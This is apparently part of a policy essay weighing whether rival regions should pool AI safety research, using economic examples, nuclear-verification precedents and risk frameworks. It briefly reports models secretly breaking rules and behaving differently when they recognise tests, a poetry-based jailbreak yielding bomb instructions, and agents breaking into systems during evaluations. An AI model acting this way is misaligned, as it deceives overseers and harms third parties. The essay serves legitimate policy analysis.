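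The new plan is more achievable, but also further from the problem of controlling AGI. Verified software would be harder for any attacker, human or AI, to break into. The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* that governments and companies took websites offline in October 2026 after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. But verifying software would not show whether a language model has hidden aims. Ammann also warns that as machines write more of the proofs, people will need to examine the specifications more carefully, because a correct proof of the wrong specification gives false confidence.

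### Other research groups

European researchers have also tested models' behaviour directly. Apollo Research, based in London, looks for signs that a model is secretly working against its developers. In 2025 it worked with OpenAI on training that reduced covert rule-breaking by the company's o3 model from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. The model also became better at recognising tests, so some of the improvement may have come from it recognising that it was being tested.

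Academics in Italy got a model to give bomb-related instructions by writing their requests as poems, according to The Star. They needed no special access to do this, unlike Apollo's study, for which OpenAI had to train the model.

### Computing power, fragmentation and dependence

Europe also has much less computing power than the United States. In Epoch AI's 2025 survey of known AI supercomputers, the United States had about 75% of the combined performance, China had 15%, and Europe and all other countries shared the remaining tenth or so. The survey covered only a small part of global capacity, but incomplete coverage can't explain so large a gap. European researchers can study open models on modest equipment, but few could train a frontier model to test an idea.

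The region's strengths are also divided between institutions. AISI has the technical staff and early access to models, while the AI Office has the power to demand documents. No European body has both, and since Britain left the EU, neither institution answers to the other. Both take part in the international network of institutes, which runs joint tests and, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, consists of nine countries and the EU. Within the EU, national authorities enforce most of the AI Act, but the AI Office alone supervises general-purpose models, so the division of enforcement matters less for frontier AI.

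Dependence on foreign companies is harder to fix with public money. Reid (2026) writes in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* that Britain lags behind the United States and China on the most advanced models and is trying to act as an "honest broker". The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) promises up to £300 million for a new laboratory to detect biological threats, including up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. These credits give British scientists tools they could not build themselves, but leave the laboratory exposed to any change in the companies' terms.

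People also move between the British government and AI companies. AISI's leaders include former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a former AI adviser to the prime minister now leads Anthropic's international affairs. AISI probably could not test frontier models well without people who have built them. But these ties can make its judgements look less independent, which is why its chair, Ian Hogarth, sold his shares in Anthropic after joining.

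Google DeepMind does much of its work in London but belongs to an American company. Britain therefore has a frontier developer and its safety researchers if they are counted by workplace, but not if they are counted by ownership. Counting by ownership would also classify a London researcher's papers as American once she moved from University College London to Google DeepMind. The workplace count better shows where the expertise is and whom a British university or AISI might recruit. Ownership matters more for access, because Google's management in California has the final say over who may study the models and how much computing power safety research receives.

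## Arguments for and against pooling safety research

Each region has strengths the others lack, which is an obvious reason to pool their safety research. Pooling could mean publishing results for others to use, dividing up the work, or checking one another's findings. People who favour cooperation often treat these as a single proposal, but each has different benefits and drawbacks.

### Sharing, specialising and replicating

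A published safety method costs the same to develop whether one laboratory uses it or a thousand. Economists call such a method a public good, because one user leaves no less for the next and the producer cannot exclude anyone. AISI's testing software, Inspect, comes close to being one. Most of the benefit of sharing such methods requires no agreement between governments.

An agreement to share costs can help to fund safety research. Suppose a method for monitoring AI agents would cost £10 million to develop and be worth £6 million to each of the three regions. A region that paid for it alone would lose £4 million, so each may wait for another to act. If the three split the cost equally, each would gain about £2.7 million.

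Specialisation produces more from the same effort if countries follow their comparative advantage. A country has a comparative advantage in a task when it gives up less other work to do it than another country would. People often use the term to mean being ahead, as Cai (2026) does in *Shared safety responsibility* when writing that the United States has a comparative advantage in multiple fields of AI. In the economic sense, a country cannot have a comparative advantage in everything, even if it is better at everything.

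Independent replication catches errors that one research community shares. Suppose a testing team overlooks a dangerous ability in one of every five models that have it. If a second team's mistakes are unrelated, both teams will overlook it in only one model out of 25. But if the mistakes come from a faulty benchmark that both teams use, the rate stays at one in five. An error in Inspect, for example, could mislead both AISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, which also uses it.

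A second test can also correct a developer's account of its own model, as CAISI's did for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Replication requires two groups to do the same work, which specialisation is meant to avoid. If China left interpretability to the United States, it would soon have few people able to check American findings.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An American research team can complete either six interpretability studies or three evaluations in a year. A Chinese team can complete either two studies or two evaluations. Each country has ten teams for one year, or ten "team-years".

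The American teams are better at both tasks, but they give up two studies for each evaluation they do, whereas the Chinese teams give up only one. China therefore has the comparative advantage in evaluations.

| Division of work | American output | Chinese output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country splits its time evenly | 30 studies, 15 evaluations | 10 studies, 10 evaluations | 40 studies, 25 evaluations |
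| China does only evaluations | 50 studies, 5 evaluations | 20 evaluations | 50 studies, 25 evaluations |

In the second case, the Americans spend 1.67 team-years on the five remaining evaluations and the other 8.33 on studies. The two countries end up with ten more studies and the same number of evaluations.

An American team needs 1.67 years to produce ten studies, so the gain disappears if working together takes more team time than that. Meetings, translation, legal advice and security checks all take time. If they took a tenth of every team's year in both countries, the total would fall back to 40 studies and 25 evaluations.

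The gain from specialising also depends on the countries' relative abilities. If a Chinese team could complete either two studies or only one evaluation, both countries would give up two studies for each evaluation, and specialising would gain nothing.

### What the example assumes

The table treats a Chinese evaluation as a substitute for an American one. This is reasonable for open-weight models, which both countries can run, but much less so for models their developers have not released. For example, while Anthropic was withholding Mythos, Chinese evaluations of other models could not have replaced AISI's test of it.

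The example also assumes that each side trusts the other's results. If American developers insisted on repeating some of the 20 Chinese evaluations, each repeat would mean two fewer studies, and five repeats would cancel the gain, though they would still have value as replication.

The arrangement also works only if both countries keep sharing. China gives up its own ten interpretability studies because it expects to use the Americans' 50. If American companies kept those studies secret, or the US government blocked their publication, China would have 20 evaluations and no interpretability research. A cautious government might therefore keep some work at home even if another country could do it more efficiently.

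Finally, the example counts every study as a gain for safety. Some safety methods also make models more capable or help attackers, and that risk varies by type of research. If a few of the ten extra studies helped somebody build a more dangerous system, the total in the table would be a poor measure of success.

Pooling safety research is easiest to justify when the work takes little coordination and is easy to check. A shared benchmark for open-weight models meets these conditions better than a joint project on the internals of an unreleased American model.

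### The case for working together

Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, distinguishes local harms from those that cross borders. Each country can use its own laws to deal with an unsafe self-driving car in Shenzhen or San Francisco, but a model that helps someone design a biological weapon endangers people everywhere. He argues that each country therefore has an interest in how well the other tests its models. Castro, vice-president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, was writing in the state-run China Daily.

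He proposes that researchers share data on failures, compare testing tools, and probe models together, while protecting intellectual property. This could "reduce redundancy" and improve coverage without requiring the two countries to adopt common laws. He also expects a commercial benefit, because a serious accident could lead other countries to impose duplicate testing requirements on American and Chinese companies.

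Some joint safety work requires trust, although Castro claims that "None of this work requires trust or political alignment". A researcher can inspect a downloaded benchmark without trusting its author. But in a joint test of a dangerous model, each side has to rely on the other not to hide its worst findings or pass them to an intelligence agency. Some duplicated research is also useful because it serves as replication.

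In Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI*, Kyle Chan makes the narrower claim that cooperation does not require broad trust. Terrorists and criminals could use AI to attack either country, so both governments would benefit from stopping them even while they compete. His claim is more convincing because neither government would have to believe that the other was generally well-intentioned.

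In 2020, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (now chair of the EU's scientific panel on AI), Jess Whittlestone, Yang Liu, Zeng Yi and Zhe Liu argued that researchers can reduce mistrust between cultures. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, they thought misunderstanding and mistrust were often bigger barriers to cooperation than fundamental disagreements over ethics. They also argued that countries can cooperate without all adopting the same standards.

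*The Short Anthropological Guide to the Study of Ethical AI* (2020), which draws on their paper, recommends publishing documents in several languages and setting up research exchanges. Translation is a cheap way to let more people use existing work. It could also prevent misunderstandings over words like *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security".

But Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors wrote about AI ethics and governance in general, before the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Some of today's mistrust comes from real conflicts of interest, including over export controls, which better translation would not resolve.

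In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) predict that China will build very powerful AI whatever the United States does. They argue that export controls have slowed China down but can only delay this outcome, partly because ten times as much computing power improves performance much less than tenfold. If they are right, the safety of the United States will eventually depend partly on how well Chinese developers control their systems.

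They also warn that Beijing might cut corners on safety if it saw American AI as a threat to the Communist Party's rule. An American policy of staying ahead could then make Chinese systems more dangerous.

### Safety as a reason to stay ahead

The main argument against pooling safety research with China is that safety depends on keeping a lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that AI is advancing faster than developers' ability to control it. He thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In his plan, companies would first admit embedded evaluators, then democratic countries would coordinate, and finally those countries would seek agreements with authoritarian governments.

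The lead over China limits how far the democracies can slow down on their own. If American companies slowed by more than their lead, Chinese projects would overtake them. Amodei believes this would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world" (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). He fears that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and that China could dominate democracies militarily if those projects avoided disaster.

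On this view, a lead gives developers time to spend on safety. Sharing research that helps a rival catch up reduces that time, even if it is safety research.

According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Amodei is open to cooperation with China but wants any agreement either to have strong verification or to be limited enough that a breach would not give one side a decisive military advantage. The narrower agreements he describes include testing models for acute risks. He considers a broad limit on the pace of development much harder, because the temptation to cheat could be enormous.

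*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, also combines the two aims. It calls for a longer American lead, to buy time and bargaining power, and for diplomacy and research on verification. Few people who want to preserve the lead are therefore committed to refusing all joint safety work.

The argument also hardly applies to pooling between the United States and Europe. Amodei's second step depends on democratic countries working together, and the American and British institutes already test models jointly. For the institutes, the burden of working together and the companies' control of access are more serious obstacles.

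### How large a lead would be enough?

In December 2026 Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance group GovAI, described asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needed to be before it could safely slow down. None of them had a clear answer, though several had told her that stricter export controls would make the country more comfortable with slowing. Amodei's essay recommends keeping the lead "as large as possible" but doesn't give a number either.

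Qian argues that the demand for a larger lead is more psychological than technical. China has trailed on Epoch AI's general index throughout the past year, yet people keep finding other reasons to think it is about to win. She examines several:

- **Talent.** Some well-known researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
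- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of Chinese electricity, and extra power cannot replace the advanced chips that China lacks.
- **Data.** Chinese surveillance is supposed to provide an advantage, but developers in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet.

She concludes that if each new worry justifies a bigger lead, "get ahead first" becomes a permanent objection to slowing down. The same would apply to a rule that America should pool safety research with China only once its lead is secure, because without a number for the required lead, nobody could say when the condition had been met.

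Her evidence on this point comes from conversations on one trip, so someone may well have a figure in mind. A larger lead can also be valuable even if nobody has decided how large a lead would be enough.

Even so, Qian's question makes it harder to use the lead as a veto. If every month of lead has some value, its defenders need to compare what a particular project would cost in lead with what it would save in safety work. Let *L* be the lead in months and *N* the months of work needed to make the next models acceptably safe. A project with China that reduces the lead by *d* months and the remaining safety work by *r* months leaves enough time if:

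N − r ≤ L − d

The project improves the position whenever *r* is greater than *d*. Suppose a shared test for deceptive agents saved two months of safety work and helped Chinese developers catch up by two weeks. Sharing the test would be worthwhile even for someone who cared only about using the American lead well. It would not be worthwhile for that person to share a training method that saved one month of safety work but shortened the lead by three months.

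The inequality leaves out another benefit of sharing research. Amodei fears a Chinese lead partly because he thinks Chinese developers would neglect alignment, so giving them better alignment methods would reduce one of the dangers he sees in that lead. It would not reduce the military danger, and could increase it if the methods made Chinese weapons more reliable.

### What a slowdown would cost

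Amodei made a more specific proposal on 30 November, suggesting a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. One such wait would fit easily within a lead of six or seven months over China. Three in a row would total six to nine months and could use up the whole lead, if developers made no other progress during them and China kept its pace.

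ChinaTalk argues that China's progress would slow if American companies slowed down. Chinese developers learn from American models, copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, and buy training data more cheaply once it is no longer new. If American companies held back their models for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have about six months' less material to learn from, and the gap between the two countries might hardly change.

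Limits on computing power would shrink the American lead by an uncertain amount. IFP's estimate that 16 times as much computing power is worth 13 months implies a little over three months per doubling, if every doubling is worth the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (November 2025) estimates that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, or roughly four to seven months per doubling. By these estimates, American companies that gave up half their computing power might lose anywhere from half to all of a seven-month lead.

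These estimates concern slowing down, which is a much bigger step than publishing a benchmark or running a joint test. Nobody has measured how much of its lead the United States would lose by sharing safety research alone. The loss from sharing evaluations is probably small compared with what Chinese developers already gain from American models.

Protecting the lead can obstruct safety research. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from users, and Anthropic believes this has reduced the data available to distillers by 90–99%. Outside safety researchers cannot see that reasoning either, unless a company makes a special arrangement, as OpenAI did for the Hugging Face investigation.

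Bauschard also questions the word "lead", because one country might have the best general model while the other has better robots or cyber defences. He thinks the differences that matter are specific ones, such as an ability to attack American infrastructure in ways that American systems could not detect or repair. Joint research can usefully be judged by whether it would give China such an ability. Helping China to detect sabotage by its own AI agents would not obviously do so.

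He also cites a warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine Foreign Policy, that Beijing might act against Taiwan or American AI companies if it thought those companies were close to AGI. In that case, a very large lead would itself be dangerous. This argument is speculative, as is much of the case for a large lead.

Companies also have a commercial interest in this dispute. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have used fear of China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Anthropic would benefit if Chinese competitors had fewer chips and could not learn from Claude, which is a reason to compare its estimates of the danger with other people's, though the danger could still be real.

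### Safety talks as a way to slow a rival

Many people in Beijing suspect that American concern about safety is a way of holding China back. Before the two governments resumed official talks, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV warned that the talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise (Catherine Thorbecke, *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, The Korea Times). In July Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, but also opposed "overstretching the national security concept".

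Amodei's essay strengthened this suspicion by asking for international coordination and tighter chip restrictions in the same plan. An editorial in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). A Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should help slow AI development under a plan designed to keep China behind.

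The corresponding American fear is that China would sign an agreement, let American companies slow down, and carry on in secret. President Trump has opposed slowing down on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari reports.

Joint research raises these fears less than a limit on development does, because running a shared test does not require anyone to stop building. But governments can use test results for political ends. If American and Chinese institutes jointly found that a Chinese model had weak safeguards, the US government could cite the finding to justify a ban. The Chinese institute would then have helped damage a Chinese company, and it might refuse to take part again.

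Thorbecke proposes keeping safety talks separate from bargaining over tariffs and chips, and aiming for "mutual visibility" instead of trust. Each side would learn what the other feared and what it was doing about it. Without that knowledge, Matt Sheehan warns in The Korea Times, leaders will assume their rivals are ignoring safety to win. Keeping the subjects apart will be difficult, because the same chips that train commercial models also train dangerous ones.

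### The risk of narrowing the field

Pooling could also lead researchers in all three regions to pursue the same ideas. Suppose each region tries a different approach to alignment with a 20% chance of success. If the approaches succeed or fail independently, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A joint programme that put all its money into one approach would need to raise that approach's chance of success from 20% to about 49% to do as well.

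Safety approaches are not fully independent, and some need more money or computing power than one region can supply. But nobody knows which will work for systems more capable than people, so variety has considerable value. For example, European groups kept working on mathematical proof while most large AI companies relied on training and testing. A joint committee that rewarded quick results on current language models might have stopped funding those groups.

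A common fund can support several approaches, as AISI's Alignment Project does. A shared benchmark creates more pressure to conform, because researchers everywhere try to improve the same score and may neglect whatever it leaves out. Pooling with China would add another difficulty, because most Chinese partners would be state-backed institutes, which give young researchers little room for unusual ideas.

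## Which kinds of safety research rivals can share

What a country has to show its partners in a joint project determines how much of its lead it gives up. Agreeing on a definition of an AI incident reveals almost nothing, but jointly studying an unreleased model could reveal how to build one. In April 2025, Bucknall and colleagues proposed a way to tell such projects apart, naming four risks of cooperating with a rival and judging how far each applies to four areas of technical work.

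### Four risks and four areas

A joint project could do harm in these ways:

- It could advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones. A country that wants to be the only one with a new ability loses by this even if its partner gains no more than anyone else.
- It could advance the rival's capabilities in particular, either through the results or through knowledge and equipment that the rival obtains for the project.
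- It could expose secrets about other strategic technologies. Researchers who want to estimate the damage AI could do to a country's digital infrastructure, for example, may need to know where that infrastructure is weak.
- It could give the rival an opening for sabotage or misuse. A partner might hide a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides use, or run harmful projects on shared computers.

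Verification carries little risk of advancing capabilities because it checks claims already made. Confirming how much computing power a training run used does not improve the model. The partners can also agree in advance what a check will reveal. The Open Skies Treaty, for instance, lets countries fly observation aircraft over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Inspection is riskier, because someone who enters a data centre to count chips also sees its security systems. A rival that helps to design a check could also build in a flaw that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such checks in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

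Protocols are written rules and procedures, such as a definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting model weights from theft. They mostly codify what everyone already knows, so sharing them reveals little. Countries sometimes use standards to favour their own companies. Chinese organisations, for example, have pushed such standards through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and then enforced them on foreign companies in China. Bucknall and colleagues consider these cases exceptional.

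Infrastructure covers the computers and software researchers use. A shared computing cluster could train a dangerous model as easily as a safe one, although the partners would be more likely to notice. Sharing software such as Inspect reveals much less about national systems.

Evaluations don't directly improve a model, but developers can use the same techniques that testers need to draw out its best performance. Telling models to "think step by step" raised their scores on many tasks, and some developers then built the instruction into their products. A test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to create that ability a score to aim for. Tests of a model's ability to help with cyber-attacks or weapons can contain sensitive expert knowledge.

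Bucknall and colleagues summarised their judgements as follows:

| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Advances the rival's capabilities | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
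| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

They conclude that rivals can share work on verification and protocols more easily than work on infrastructure or evaluations, though they do not rule out any of the four areas. The case is clear for protocols but less clear for verification, which does only slightly better than evaluations on three of the risks and no better on the opportunity for harm.

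The ratings are expert judgements, and each rating covers very different projects. For example, Inspect and a shared cluster are both infrastructure, but a government could safely download Inspect and have good reason to refuse the cluster. Bucknall and colleagues did not assess benefits. Protocols are safe to share partly because they contain little new knowledge, which also limits what anyone can gain from them.

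### How a safety method makes models more useful

Reinforcement learning from human feedback shows why safety and capability are hard to separate. A model writes two answers to the same request, A and B, and a person chooses the better one. After many such choices, developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r* that predicts what people will choose:

P(person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

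If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Developers then train the original model to write answers that earn high scores.

This procedure can train a model for purposes other than safety. The model learns to give the answers people prefer, whether those are refusals to explain how to build a bomb or computer code that works. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. Models trained this way also made up facts less often and produced less toxic text. OpenAI used the same approach to build ChatGPT. A country that had shared the technique to make a rival's models better behaved would also have helped the rival build a successful product.

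*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, calls this technique directly dual use because it could train a model to support either freedom and equality or Communist Party ideology. The commentary also describes less direct ways that safety research can improve capabilities. Developers could turn a test of hacking skill into training material. In a few cases, interpretability discoveries have inspired more efficient model designs, which are especially useful to Chinese developers with limited access to chips.

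Even a method that improves only safety could increase danger by encouraging riskier use. RAND compares this to seatbelts and brakes, which may encourage people to drive faster. For example, an army might put a more reliable but still flawed model in charge of a weapon it would otherwise have left to people. Bucknall and colleagues mention that safety advances can make systems more suitable for deployment, but give the problem much less attention than RAND does.

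RAND therefore prefers to keep technical matters out of talks with China. It suggests discussing risk management, "red lines" for dangerous capabilities, and incident reporting. China has practical experience with incident reporting because all three of its AI regulations at the time required some form of it. RAND accepts that skilled Chinese researchers would probably discover most American techniques anyway, but argues that delaying them by even a few months could matter if progress accelerates.

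### Where the two governments' concerns overlap

The two sides can want different things on a topic even when it is safe to discuss. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for common ground in 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read the documents line by line and sorted 430 passages by the risk or governance method they discussed. Two of them then independently judged how closely the countries' positions matched on each topic, and settled disagreements by discussion.

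| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users, unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety, consulting a wide range of groups |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions, bias, lack of interpretability, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity | Evaluations, adversarial testing, outside audits, licensing or registration, watermarking |
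| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, limits on data and computing power, liability, pilot schemes |

Moderate overlap can hide important differences. Documents from both countries covered chemical dangers, but CAICT's benchmark grouped hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography as content a model should not produce. The American concern was how much a model would add to a weapon-maker's abilities. American documents also expressed more hope about using interpretability to govern AI, while Chinese documents mostly treated the opacity of models as an inherent problem.

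The documents date from April 2024 or earlier, and the American ones rely heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump has since rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues found much less Chinese than American discussion of models escaping human control. That finding is out of date, because TC260's Framework 3.0 covers escape and deception in detail.

Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that governments discuss testing for national-security risks and keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and criminals. They would leave technical standards for reliability and robustness to separate discussions about commercial products. Experts would discuss newer ideas, such as using AI to test AI, in unofficial dialogues.

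All three publications suggest that rivals can discuss how to manage AI risks without revealing how to build better models. Siddiqui was a lead author of both academic studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be. RAND would mostly avoid technical work with rivals, whereas Bucknall and colleagues favour joint research on verification, which is highly technical.

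Their advice on national-security testing also seems to conflict. Siddiqui and colleagues want the two governments to discuss it, while Bucknall and colleagues consider such evaluations among the most sensitive. Both can be right if the governments discuss which dangers to test for and which results should cause alarm, but keep the tests themselves secret. Siddiqui and colleagues found only weak overlap on RAND's safer topics, risk assessments and disclosure, so talks on these may leak little but still produce no agreement.

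### Locks for nuclear weapons

The best-known precedent for sharing safety technology with a rival is the permissive action link, a lock for nuclear weapons whose basic designs the United States gave the Soviet Union. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says it should stop terrorists with a stolen bomb, deranged American officers, and allies who might want to use American weapons for their own purposes. President Kennedy ordered the locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those for non-American forces, in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962).

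Because the early locks were simple, the United States could share them without revealing its weapon designs. It has revealed little about how its locks work in practice, and Bellovin notes that much more is public about the explosive part of a nuclear weapon than about its controls.

Complex safety technologies are harder for rivals to share. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises a study by Jeffrey Ding, which found that sharing them requires close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. An engineer can explain a simple weapon lock in general terms, but fitting an advanced one may require detailed knowledge of the weapon.

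The United States did not make the same arrangement with China or Pakistan that it had made with the Soviet Union. According to RAND, a lack of earlier contact between experts was an obstacle in both cases, although circumstances otherwise tended to favour sharing. American officials also feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had better control over them. This is an example of RAND's seatbelt problem, because locks meant to make the weapons safer could have increased the risk.

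### Measuring each other's explosions

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists worked together directly. A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but a dispute over how to check compliance delayed ratification. In 1987 specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories joined the diplomats in Geneva. The two governments then agreed to explode one bomb at each country's test site and let both teams measure both explosions, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*.

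Each side brought its own equipment. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site* records that in July 1988 the US Air Force loaded 130,000 pounds (59 tonnes) of equipment for the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk. The first explosion was in Nevada on 17 August. According to Discover's *testing nuclear weapons is more important than ever*, seven leading Soviet nuclear scientists watched from the control room, while Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, worried that a failed test would damage the credibility of American weapons.

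The Americans preferred a method called CORRTEX, which used a cable buried near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and electrical pulses showed how quickly the cable shortened. Scientists could calculate the size of the explosion from that speed. Both countries shared access to their test sites, their measuring methods and the results. Neither had to explain how its bomb worked, because CORRTEX measured the shock wave in the surrounding rock.

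After the second explosion, on 14 September, the White House said the experiment had shown that CORRTEX was effective and non-intrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). It had an interest in saying so, because it wanted the Soviet Union to accept the method for routine use. But the two sides did agree on a way to check the limit, and the treaty was in force by 1990.

Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet delegation in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to talk with American nuclear physicists. This supports RAND's view that contact between experts makes later cooperation easier. But relations had been improving since Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, so the experiment built trust but also resulted partly from trust that already existed.

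### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A permissive action link locks a nuclear weapon against unauthorized use without making it more powerful. Training an AI model on human feedback, however, changes the model itself and can make it more useful. A separate program that monitors an AI agent and can stop it is more like the lock, although it could still encourage people to give the agent riskier tasks.

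AI verification also has no single measure equivalent to a bomb's explosive yield. The closest is the computing power used in training, which engineers can measure, but two models trained with the same amount can behave very differently. Some models also appear to recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, which a bomb cannot do.

Access to a model is also more dangerous than the access Soviet scientists had to the American bomb, which they could not take home. Someone who copies a model's weights has the whole model. In 1988 the two governments also controlled their own weapons and test sites, whereas private companies own the leading American models. The US government could promise China a joint test of a leading model only if the company that owns it agreed or Congress gave the government new powers.

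The experiment is therefore a better precedent for checking computing use than for testing a model's behaviour. Even for computing use, it is only a partial guide, because the two countries already had a treaty limit to check and no comparable limit exists for AI.

### Interpretability and tests for biological weapons

Bucknall and colleagues did not rate interpretability. They flagged tests related to biological weapons as sensitive, but did not settle which parts rivals could share. The ratings below are inferences from applying their framework to both cases, and they include a "high" rating that does not appear in the original table.

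| Work with a rival | Advances capabilities everywhere | Advances the rival's capabilities | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability methods, tried on open-weight models | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Minimal | Minimal to moderate |
| Interpretability of an unreleased model | Minimal to moderate | High | Moderate | High |
| Biological tests: warning levels and scores for open-weight models | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal |
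| Biological tests: questions, answers and ways to draw out ability | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | High | High |

Whether rivals can share interpretability research depends more on access to the model than on the method. If researchers in Beijing and California already have the weights for the same version of Alibaba's Qwen, they can study it together without either revealing a model the other lacks. If they studied an unreleased Claude model together, the Chinese team could learn how Anthropic builds its models and might be able to copy the weights.

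Some risk remains even with open models. The knowledge that lets researchers find the source of a refusal inside a model also lets others remove the refusal. RAND warns that interpretability might also lead to more efficient designs, but researchers can rarely predict which findings will. Blocking the whole field for that reason would give up a lot of safety work to prevent a few uncertain gains in capability.

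Biological tests contain secrets about weapons that are unrelated to AI. A good question reveals which step the examiners think is difficult, and its answer may explain how to overcome it. Two institutes could avoid exchanging this knowledge by running their own secret tests on the same ten open-weight models and comparing only the scores. If both tests ranked the models in a similar order, each institute would have some reason to trust the other's work. The evidence would be weak, because more capable models tend to do better on almost any test. The institutes could also give the models a shared set of harmless laboratory questions, to help estimate how much of the agreement came from general ability.

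Secure computing environments may eventually allow closer comparisons. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations in which one party can test another's model while the test data stays private. Rivals would still need to trust the hardware and software, which could contain backdoors.

### Does publication settle the question?

Working with a rival on a method that is already public reveals little more, which is a good argument for cooperating on published benchmarks and on interpretability of open models. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, claimed more broadly that safety and performance are separate streams of research, and that countries can therefore coordinate on security while restricting work that improves performance. It said this is why companies are often willing to publish safety research on evaluations and on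 tracing the origin of AI-generated content.

Separating safety from performance works fairly well for tracing content but poorly for human feedback, which improves both. Papers also leave out much of what a rival would want. A paper rarely includes all the practical knowledge its authors gained from failed attempts, though a visiting researcher could learn some of it by working with them. Some information is never published, such as the training details that OpenAI cut from METR's report.

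Publishing safety research on biological weapons can be more dangerous than sharing it privately with a rival government. A large state probably has its own experts, so it would learn less from a set of test questions than a small terrorist group would. Two governments might reasonably share material that neither should publish if they were confident that both could keep it secret. Rivals can already read much ordinary research because it is published, but governments still have to decide whether to share the most sensitive work.

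### Do the 2025 judgements hold for agents?

Bucknall and colleagues wrote before the agent incidents of 2026, and their judgement on evaluations now looks too optimistic for tests of hacking agents. They worried that a rival might misuse its access during a joint test, but thought such misuse was unlikely to go completely undetected. Yet Anthropic did not notice three break-ins by its own models until it reviewed its old test runs. If a company can miss break-ins in its own tests, a foreign partner could miss them too.

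Joint tests now carry a risk from the agent itself. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, though no one at OpenAI intended it. If that had happened in a joint test by American and Chinese institutes, each government might have suspected the other of ordering the attack. The partners would need to agree beforehand on who could stop the test, who would keep the records and how they would warn a victim. For tests that let agents attack software, it is more realistic to rate the opening for harm as "moderate" or higher.

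Sharing an automatically scored test can also give away more than it did in 2025. Chen and colleagues' agents used benchmark scores to find better alignment methods, and similar agents could probably use a hacking test to find ways to make a model better at hacking. A fixed set of computer security questions would be much less useful for this than a full simulated network with automatic scoring.

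The judgement on protocols has held up better. Agents can cross borders within minutes, so a shared definition of an incident and an agreed way to report one are more useful than before. The reporting format is still safe to share, but a completed report may not be, because it can describe an unrepaired flaw or reveal how a company trained its agents. Governments could first exchange the time of an attack and the systems affected, then send technical details once the victim has repaired the flaw.

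Verification's low risk ratings still apply to checks on the computing power used in training. Such checks would not have shown what OpenAI's agents were doing, because the danger came from how they acted during a test. Verifying a claim about agents may require records of their actions, which can contain trade secrets and customers' data. Sharing those records is riskier than sharing a count of chips, and closer in risk to a joint evaluation.

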